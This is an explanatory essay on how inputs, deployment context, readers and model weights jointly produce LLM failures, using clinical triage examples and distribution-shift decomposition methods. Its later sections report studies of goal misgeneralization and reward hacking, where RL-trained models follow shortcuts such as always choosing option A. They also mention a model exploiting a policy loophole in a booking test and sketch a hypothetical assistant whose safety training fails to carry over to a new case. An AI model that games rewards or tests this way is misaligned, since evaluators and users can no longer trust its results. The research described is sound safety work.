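# How inputs, deployment context and readers determine which AI failures occur

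## The model, its inputs, its callers and its readers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine which replies a given text is likely to produce, and these normally stay fixed after release until the developer puts out a new version. The model's failure rate still varies, because it also depends on the inputs that people and programs send, the software that carries requests and replies, and the people who read the replies. The same model can therefore do well in a test and badly in a product, or well for one customer and badly for another.

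Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care, is a convenient example of this because researchers have run the same models on the same cases under many conditions, and the consequences of a wrong answer are easy to understand.

### One request from writer to reader

A hypothetical clinic has a triage assistant on its website. A patient types that her asthma has been bad since last night and that four puffs of her inhaler helped for only an hour. The clinic's software inserts her message into a longer prompt, which instructs the model to begin with EMERGENCY, TODAY or ROUTINE and then advise the patient. The software sends the prompt to an endpoint, a network address where a provider runs a model to answer requests. The model replies: "TODAY. This is more than a routine flare-up, so come to the clinic this afternoon. If you become too breathless to finish a sentence,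 call an ambulance." The software reads the first word, reserves an afternoon appointment and shows the patient the rest. She reads it and comes in. The clinic's doctors would have given her the same advice.

The model is only one link in that chain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters together with their architecture, the specification a computer needs to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these parts. A model alone is therefore not a system, because it has no way to receive inputs or affect its environment. A Chinese court drew this distinction in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss. It convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material, and placed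 the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the material.

The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the code that builds the prompt and reads the reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists building prompts, processing answers, calling external tools and managing state among its jobs. An agent is a model in a harness that acts through tools over many steps. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; active management of what enters the model's prompt; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The clinic's assistant does not meet these conditions, since it makes one call and stops. It would meet them if the clinic let it search patient records, book appointments and continue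 until it had settled the case, with ordinary code to block improper bookings. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which a single call is the limiting case of an agent.

That difference matters little. A second use of "harness" causes more confusion, because researchers also apply the word to software that feeds a test dataset to a model and grades the replies. De Macedo distinguishes the two by when they act. An evaluation harness measures the work afterwards, while an agent harness steers it as it happens. Either one can be the caller. "Deployment context" covers whatever calls the model and handles its reply, whether that is a test dataset, a hosted endpoint or an agent.

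### Changing one link at a time

A different message can change the model's reply even if the clinic's software stays the same. The patient's brother might type for her, report the same symptoms and add that she worries too much. Her doctors would not change their advice because of that remark, but the model's reply may now begin with ROUTINE. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases under 16 conditions. In borderline cases, the odds of a shifted recommendation rose almost twelvefold when family or friends played down the symptoms, though the confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6). Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

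The script a message is written in can affect a model's accuracy. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India, where 83% of the Hindi messages came in Roman letters. Models sorted these messages less accurately than messages in native script. To separate the effect of script from that of content, the researchers also translated 453 test prompts into both scripts, keeping the clinical content constant. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the Roman versions, on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Converting the real Roman-letter messages back into native script before triage raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0, with no change to either model. Statisticians call such changes in a model's inputs distribution shift, which has several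 formal kinds.

Suppose the patient's own message is restored and the model gives word for word the same reply as when everything worked, but a programmer has edited the harness. The new code searches the whole reply for one of the three labels, ignoring case, instead of reading only the first word. It looks for "routine" first, finds it in "more than a routine flare-up", and offers an appointment in two weeks.

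A caller can also cause failures through the answer format it requires. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When limited to a single letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Free text did worse when the same group reran the four emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health test on six models. On the same patient-style messages, free-text answers recommended less urgent care than required 50% of the time, compared with 21% for forced-letter answers. In every free-text shortfall, the model advised being seen the same day, which the graders had to map onto a four-point scale as "within 24 to 48 hours".

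In the next case, the harness is restored and only the patient changes. The new patient reads the same reply, focuses on its last sentence, notices that he can still finish his sentences and decides that he doesn't need to come in. The reply was accurate, but it contained two instructions and he acted on the wrong one. In a similar example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, a user reports feeling dizzy. The reply contains relevant medical content, but the one step the user should take, answering a question about the symptoms, comes only at the end, where a dizzy person may well miss it.

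The remaining link is the model itself. The clinic switches to a cheaper model, keeps everything else the same, and receives ROUTINE for the original message. The difference between models can be large. In the asthma experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 25 times on the forced-letter prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded 25 times on the same prompt.

### Where the standard sits

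A failure is an outcome that falls short of a stated standard. The clinic could set that standard for the model's reply, the action its software takes, or the decision the patient makes, and whether a failure has occurred depends on which it chooses.

| What changed | Model's reply | Software's action | Patient's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| Input: the brother's remark | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
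| Deployment context: the label search | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reader: another patient | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Weights: a cheaper model | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

An audit of replies alone would miss two of the four failures, the label search and the confused patient. Auditing only patients' decisions would catch all four but wouldn't show where any of them began. Even a full row of the table isn't enough to identify the cause, because a changed input and a changed model look the same in it.

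Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that three models passed one of these standards, the accuracy of the output, but failed another, the accuracy of the reader's answer. When given ten medical scenarios directly, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and assigned each at random to one of the models or to a control group free to use any other source. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. The transcripts show that only part of this gap came from how participants read the answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, in good part because participants had left out symptoms. The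 rest of the gap arose after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

The same choice arises outside medicine. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes an agent's closing message, such as "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking test and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better.

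Safety is even harder to judge from the reply alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the engineering of hazardous systems to argue that a component such as a model can be reliable, but safety is a property only of the wider system in which it operates. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that does less harm by spilling water in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

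Standards can also be wrong, or at least open to dispute, so some recorded model failures are disagreements between doctors. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician reviewed 15 contested answers, and the advice the physician thought right fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of them.

### The outcome as a function of four things

All of this fits into one expression:

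outcome = F(weights, input, deployment context, reader)

F is the chain itself, and it unpacks into four steps:

- prompt = wrap(input)
- reply = model(prompt)
- action = handle(reply)
- decision = read(reply, action)

The weights determine the "model" step, and the reader determines the "read" step. The deployment context affects both "wrap" and "handle", so a caller can cause a failure before or after the model runs, even if the model is good. We then compare the reply, the action or the decision with the standard.

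Holding three factors fixed means rerunning the request with the same values for those three and a new value for the fourth. If the outcome changes, the fourth factor caused the change. In practice, each factor is hard to hold fixed for a different reason.

A clinic that rents its model through an endpoint does not control the weights, and third parties may update the model (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). The clinic must therefore request a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and record which version answered. The inputs being compared must also match exactly. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) kept the clinical text identical to the byte and varied only whether the prompt included the instruction to answer with a letter. This allowed the researchers to look inside three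 small models for the point at which the two formats diverged. While the models were processing the case, simple classifiers trained on their internal activations could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly under both formats. The difference appeared later, where the model selects its letter, though clinical information that the study did not measure may also have differed.

Readers are the hardest to hold constant, because a person can read a reply for the first time only once. Researchers instead randomly assign comparable people to different conditions, as Bean and colleagues did.

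Most systems generate each reply partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time with all four factors unchanged. F is therefore better read as giving a probability of success, which takes repeated trials to estimate. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Comparing one run of such an agent before a change with one run after it is weak evidence of whether the change had an effect.

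Changing one factor at a time can also miss interaction effects, which appear only when two factors change together. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 ChatGPT Health cases in both the original wording and a patient's wording, and collected answers to each as letters and as free text. Switching from letters to free text lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the original wording (81.8% to 80.6%) and by nearly six on the patient's wording (84.4% to 78.7%). The extra loss is an interaction effect, and a tester who tried free text only on the original wording would have missed it and judged free text harmless.

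### Where the factors overlap

The four factors are not perfectly separate. They run into each other in two places.

A message contains information about the person who wrote it. The clinic's patient both writes the message and reads the reply, so replacing her with another patient changes both the input and the reader. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested the effect of the input alone. They rewrote clinical cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain, and compared five models with practising physicians. Because a rewrite could accidentally change the clinical content, they repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy shifted by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B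 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. No patient read the replies, so the whole effect came from the text.

A workable rule is to count clues about who a person is as input when they change the reply, and to use "reader" only when discussing what someone does with a finished reply. The rule is awkward when the reply should depend on who will read it, since good advice for a frightened patient may differ from good advice for a nurse.

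The other overlap concerns agents, which produce part of their own later input. Suppose the clinic's assistant, now an agent, searches the records, misreads an entry and writes a note that the patient has no history of asthma. Ten steps later that note is part of the prompt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect later answers in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns, then changed the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models were also affected, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not.

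Whether the false note counts as input depends on whether one is examining a single call or the whole run. The note is input to the call at step ten. For the run as a whole, only what came from outside is input, and the weights and the harness produced the note together. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, face a similar difficulty when sorting the causes of incidents, because system and context are sometimes hard to separate. They advise choosing whichever category best points to a remedy. If a routine check of each note against the patient's record would have caught the error, the clinic does best to classify it under the harness, even though a better model might never have made it.

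## Kinds of input change and how much of a loss each explains

Distribution shift comes in three standard kinds. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. P describes the setting in which developers trained or tested a model, and Q the setting in which people use it. P(x) is then how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is the right one, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define the kinds by what changes and what stays fixed:

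- Covariate shift: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x)
- Label shift: P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x|y) = Q(x|y)
- Concept shift: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), but P(x) = Q(x)

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) drops the last condition and counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift. This definition is more useful because the mix of inputs and the right answers often change together.

If the clinic's triage assistant starts serving a nursing home, messages about falls become common and messages about sports injuries become rare, but the right advice for any particular message stays the same. This kind of change is called covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give another example, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

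Winter brings label shift. More of the clinic's patients have flu, although people with flu describe it just as they did in summer.

Concept shift would occur if new guidance said that anyone whose inhaler helps for less than four hours should go straight to hospital. The asthma message that was correctly labelled TODAY last month should then be labelled EMERGENCY.

The kinds of input change overlap. Suppose people with flu send 5% of the clinic's messages in summer and 30% in winter, and 80% of people with flu mention fever and aches, compared with 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a message mentioning both symptoms comes from someone with flu 30% of the time in summer and 77% of the time in winter. The label shift has also changed P(y|x), so the change from summer to winter also fits the broader definition of concept shift.

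### Shifts without failures, and failures without shifts

None of these shifts has to raise the error rate. The mix can move towards easier inputs, or the change can affect something the model does not use. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a shift in two variables, only one of which mattered. The model did not use the other, and it had no effect on the right answer, but three existing shift-detection methods flagged both. Language models also have some tolerance for mild covariate shift because their training data is so broad. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), their performance can still fall abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

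Failures can also occur without any shift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat distribution shift as one of several sources of error. Others include facts with no learnable pattern, falsehoods in the training data and models that are poor at the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The question may well be unusual, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training data, V3's weakness at the task probably explains more of its error than the unusual question does.

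Concept shift is the hardest kind to notice because the inputs can look familiar. The asthma message is identical before and after the new guidance, so software that checks for unusual messages would not flag it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a word that used to express a negative opinion but has become slang for something good.

Sometimes the cause is something the input leaves out. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that existing methods handle only variables a model can pick up from the text, and that shifts in other variables can compromise evaluation and training. For example, if the nursing home's residents have weaker lungs and don't mention it, the same words describe a more dangerous condition.

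*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which concept shift contributed most to losses across a wide range of real shifts. This is a reason to check for concept shift but not to assume it, because in some of the cases below nearly all of the loss comes from a change in the mix of inputs.

### Splitting a loss between the mix and the relation

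When the mix of inputs and the right answers change at once, separating their effects on the error rate is harder than it looks. Suppose a model gets 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard cases wrong. In testing, 80% of cases are easy, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%. In use, only half are easy, and the right answers to some hard cases have changed, which raises the error rate on hard cases to 30%. The overall error rate rises by 9.5 percentage points, to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5%.

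We can apply the two changes in either order, and the order affects how much of the rise each one explains. If we change the mix first, with half the cases hard and the old error rates, the error is 12.5%. The mix then explains 4.5 points of the rise, and the relation between inputs and answers explains the other 5.0. If we change the relation first, with the old mix and the new error rates, the error is 10%. The relation then explains 2.0 points and the mix 7.5.

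Neither order is more correct. Their results differ by 3 points because of an interaction effect. The extra 10 points of error on hard cases apply to 20% of cases under the old mix and 50% under the new one.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average error on input x under the old and new relations, and let E_P, E_Q and E_S be averages over inputs drawn from P, Q and a third distribution, S. The error in testing is E_P[R_P] and the error in use is E_Q[R_Q].

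To isolate the relation, we have to compare R_P with R_Q on the same inputs. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both settings, because nobody can observe R_P for an input that never appeared in P. S is therefore a shared distribution, containing only inputs found in both. Adding and subtracting the two averages over S gives

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

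The terms in S cancel, so the equation holds whatever S is. The first bracket is large when use brings more of the hard inputs that training already contained. The middle bracket is the loss from the changed relation. The last is large when the model does badly on inputs that are common in use but were rare or absent in training. For S itself, Cai and colleagues choose

S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

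which is high only where an input is common in both settings. In the example, easy cases get 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 and hard cases get 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143. Scaled to add up to 1, these make a mix of 68.3% easy and 31.7% hard. On that mix the error is 9.8% under the old relation and 12.9% under the new one, so the three terms are about 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 points (they add up to 9.5 before rounding).

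The two orders turn out to be special cases of the same equation, with S set to one of the original mixes:

| Mix used for the comparison | Hard cases | Mix, first term | Relation | Mix, last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing mix (relation first) | 20% | 0 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Smaller of P(x) and Q(x), rescaled | 28.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Cai and colleagues' formula | 31.7% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Use mix (mix first) | 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0 |

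The order of the two settings no longer matters in the formula, because swapping P and Q leaves S unchanged and only reverses the terms.

The choice of S still affects the result, though. The second row of the table uses another symmetric definition that Cai and colleagues consider, which attributes slightly less of the rise to the relation. Another option keeps only inputs whose frequencies in the two settings are similar enough. Hard cases here are 2.5 times as common in use as in testing, so a cut-off at double would exclude them and attribute the whole rise to the mix. The researchers advise against this option because its results depend heavily on the threshold. In their experiments, the other two definitions led to similar conclusions.

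With real data, nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which setting an input came from. They weight each input from P by the estimated probability that it came from Q, and each input from Q by the estimated probability that it came from P. This gives the most weight to inputs that could plausibly have come from either setting.

### Predicting employment in Maryland

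Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they already knew. They used 2018 US census data from West Virginia to train a model to predict whether someone had a job, and deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. In two more experiments, they trained models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under, then tested them on the general population.

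| Training data → data in use | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | New or rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, no education variable | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 or under → everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under → everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy. In the Maryland case, the changed relation accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. Its standard error is about 1 point, so this finding is fairly secure, while the 0.78 for harder familiar inputs is indistinguishable from zero. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included reached 70% in Maryland without any training data from that state. The decomposition showed that the relation had changed but did not identify education, so an analyst would have to think of it.

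In the second case, the researchers trained a new model on people of all ages, and accuracy on the general population rose from 66% to 73%. In the third, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results only loosely fit the idea that familiar but under-represented inputs should be handled by reweighting and unfamiliar ones by collecting new data, because the largest term in the third case was still the one for new or rare inputs. Cai and colleagues recommend treating the two mix terms as much the same in practice.

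The Maryland case also shows that the variables included in x determine whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift. If x includes education, the states differ mainly in their mix of people, which is covariate shift. If x leaves education out, the same difference looks like concept shift, because people with the same recorded traits seem to have different chances of having a job in each state.

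The researchers found a similar effect in satellite images, where they ran the decomposition on two models' internal features instead of the raw images. A standard model lost 7.4 points on later images from a different mix of regions, and nearly all of the loss came from the mix. A second model, trained to make its features look alike in both settings, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from the changed relation. The training had hidden the covariate shift without making the model more accurate on the new images.

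### Finding the variables responsible

Knowing that the mix has changed is of limited help to a hospital that records dozens of variables. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, add a second level. They first divide the loss among a few baseline variables such as age and sex, the remaining inputs, and the relation. Then they ask how well a shift in only some of the remaining inputs would reproduce the pattern of losses across different groups of people. The score for a set of variables s is

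v(s) = 1 − (average squared gap between the loss that s predicts and the actual loss) / (average squared actual loss)

A score of 1 means a shift in those variables alone explains the whole pattern. Shapley attribution then divides the credit among the individual variables.

They applied this to a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, and covariate shift explained most of the difference. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did not help. The hierarchical method singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past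 substance use.

A model that predicted whether people had public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but only 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in the relation between the model's inputs and insurance coverage. Income was the most important variable, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

An average can also hide a large loss in one group. Singh and colleagues therefore test first whether any sizeable subgroup has an unacceptable loss, and then which variables could explain it. When they moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. The method flagged the number of emergency department visits under both covariate and concept shift, which can indicate that a variable's definition has changed.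 In this case, the two hospitals extracted the number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

This last case shows how one of the four factors can be mistaken for another. In the numbers it looked like a change in the patients, but the fault was in the software that prepared the model's inputs, which is part of the deployment context. A decomposition can locate a loss in the inputs without showing why the inputs differ.

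The hierarchical methods also have limits. Both measure the relation on the new mix of inputs, which amounts to changing the mix first, so in the easy-and-hard example they would report 4.5 and 5.0 points. They can also disagree with each other. For the same insurance task in the same two states, Feng and colleagues had pointed to income, but Singh and colleagues found that demographic variables could explain the losses. One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues' method treats age, sex and race as baseline variables and never scores them individually.

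### Why free text strains these methods

All of these methods need labelled cases from both settings, because a developer can't calculate a model's error in use without them. Cai and colleagues assume that a developer has enough labelled cases from the new setting to evaluate a model but not enough to train one. Readmission labels take no extra effort to collect, because each patient either returns within 30 days or does not.

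A triage reply has no such label, so someone has to judge it. Several replies may be acceptable, and doctors disagree, as they did over the contested answers in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. If different people grade the test replies and the replies given in deployment, the change of graders can look exactly like concept shift.

The other requirement is that the inputs in the two settings overlap. Many people in a census share the same age, marital status and occupation, but two patients hardly ever write the same message. If a classifier can tell which setting almost every message came from, the shared distribution depends on the few messages it cannot place. If the two settings have no inputs in common, the decomposition is not valid.

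In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) grouped real prompts to OpenAI's models by month, type of user and region. They compared the groups using MAUVE, which measures the similarity between collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts from different regions overlapped very little, scoring about 0.05, while random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

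They also fine-tuned three small models on prompts and replies from each group. Each fine-tuned model then answered prompts from another group, as did a copy fine-tuned on that group's data, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Groups differ by | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

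The average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Over time, the shift and the losses grew together, as expected. Across the three rows, however, the size of the shift does not reliably predict the loss. Prompts from different types of user were the most alike, yet the models lost almost as often as they did between regions. Such a lopsided result is hard to attribute to the mix of prompts alone, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the mix from that of the relation.

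Replacing the text with something coarser can get around the lack of overlap. Singh and colleagues converted online comments into lists of 768 numbers and could then detect losses in a model that identified toxic comments. But their method can explain such losses variable by variable only if someone has specified the concepts in advance. The clinic might record each message's main symptom, its script and whether a relative wrote it. This would create plenty of overlap, but anything the clinic didn't record could then appear as a changed relation, as education did in Maryland.

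### Defining "out of distribution" for language models

An input is out of distribution when it falls outside what the model's training covered. It is hard to say which inputs those are when a model was trained on a large part of the internet. Researchers have recently tried several ways to make the term precise.

One approach is to train a small model on data that the researchers control completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors. The researchers can then add errors to a chosen share of words and know that the model has hardly ever seen any. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters and distinguishes three levels of novelty. If a model has trained on A P P L, the same string is in distribution, P A L P is a new combination of familiar parts, and A P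 P Y is out of distribution because the letter Y is new. These definitions are exact, but they require a complete list of the model's training data.

For reasoning, the relevant novelty may be in the solution method rather than the wording. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) counts a problem as out-of-distribution only if both the problem and the way of breaking it into steps fall outside the training data. This excludes a strangely worded problem with a familiar solution. The paper also acknowledges that there is no well-defined way to measure how complex a combination of steps an ordinary problem in natural language requires.

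Seegmiller and Preum measure shift only against the prompts used in fine-tuning. A developer can calculate this shift, but a prompt that is unlike the fine-tuning data may still resemble text in the much larger dataset used for initial training.

Hodge and colleagues draw a distinction that is more practical for a clinic deciding which messages its assistant should handle. They separate inputs outside the system's intended domain from inputs inside it that the training data covers poorly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even if the training data contains only a few examples. A message about a sick dog is outside the clinic's domain, and the assistant should decline it. A message from one of the clinic's own patients in Hindi written in Roman letters is inside the domain, so if the model handles it badly, the clinic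 needs better data, a better model or a step that converts the script first.

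## What fails on new inputs: ability, goal or safeguard

A developer who knows that an input lies outside a model's training data still can't tell what will go wrong, or whether anything will. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two different ways. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order it had to discover. During training it often shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

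When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead kept the view normal and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently around the obstacles, collected one penalty after another and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had been rewarded in training only for visiting the right spheres, and it could observe the penalties.

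The agent lost its ability when its view was turned upside down. With the anti-expert, it kept its ability, but its goal was to follow its partner, which had matched the intended goal only in training. This second failure is goal misgeneralization. Language models can fail in a third way because developers also train them to be safe. Their ability may carry over to a new kind of input while their safety training does not.

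The clinic's triage assistant could fail in all these ways:

- Ability: it can't make sense of a Hindi message in Roman letters and picks a label more or less at random.
- Goal: urgent cases in its training data happened to come with long descriptions, so it learned to sort by length. A patient who types only "can't breathe" gets ROUTINE.
- Safeguard: its safety training covered patients asking to change their own doses. A carer at the nursing home asks about a resident's sedative, and it gives fluent instructions for raising the dose.

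In goal misgeneralization, a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but performs a different task well instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the model wants anything. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. They call this definition provisional, and "quickly" is open to interpretation.

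### Goal misgeneralization in games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments designed to show the effect. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The agents learned to play video games with computer-generated levels, then played levels in which one regular feature had changed.

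| Game | In training | At test time | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Goal is a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
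| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it had no use for before opening the last chests |

In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earned a reward. While keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good way to open many chests. The maze with a line is less clear-cut because nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered, so going to the gem is a failure only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

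The same behaviour can also fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall that stood beside the coin in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. But its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

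More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields. In longer games, the agents themselves changed the conditions by destroying the monsters. Agents that had trained only on 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always around, then kept collecting shields, while agents that had trained on 100-step games switched to apples.

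The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Language models that keep the ability

An early example with a language model involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher did well with one unknown or three. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first.

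Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment more similar to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. A copy trained on shuffled options scored 67%.

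Lost ability doesn't seem to explain all of the model's errors, even though its score of 26% is about what guessing would give. On 29% of the test questions by a numerical check, or 43% by another model's judgement, its written reasoning reached the right number, but it then picked a wrong option. These cases make up roughly 40 to 60% of its errors. The others may well reflect lost ability, so one model can show both failures at once. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut.

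Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, removed the difference in content by using identical questions under two labels, A and B. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond in one of two styles, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero.

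A short calculation shows why. Let w_i be the share of answers in style i, and r_i the average reward that style earns on the training questions. Reinforcement learning increases the total, Σ w_i r_i. If each share depends on an adjustable score η_i, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i), the scores change at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − Σ_j w_j r_j)

A style therefore gains if its reward is above the current average and loses if it is below. Only training questions count toward r_i, so Alice's refusals under label B don't affect whether training selects her.

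Barzdukas and colleagues built this model to fail, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Still, the example proves that the same update can cause success in training and failure elsewhere while the model keeps the ability. In another version, which used years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks but left it poor on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

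### Safety training that does not reach the input

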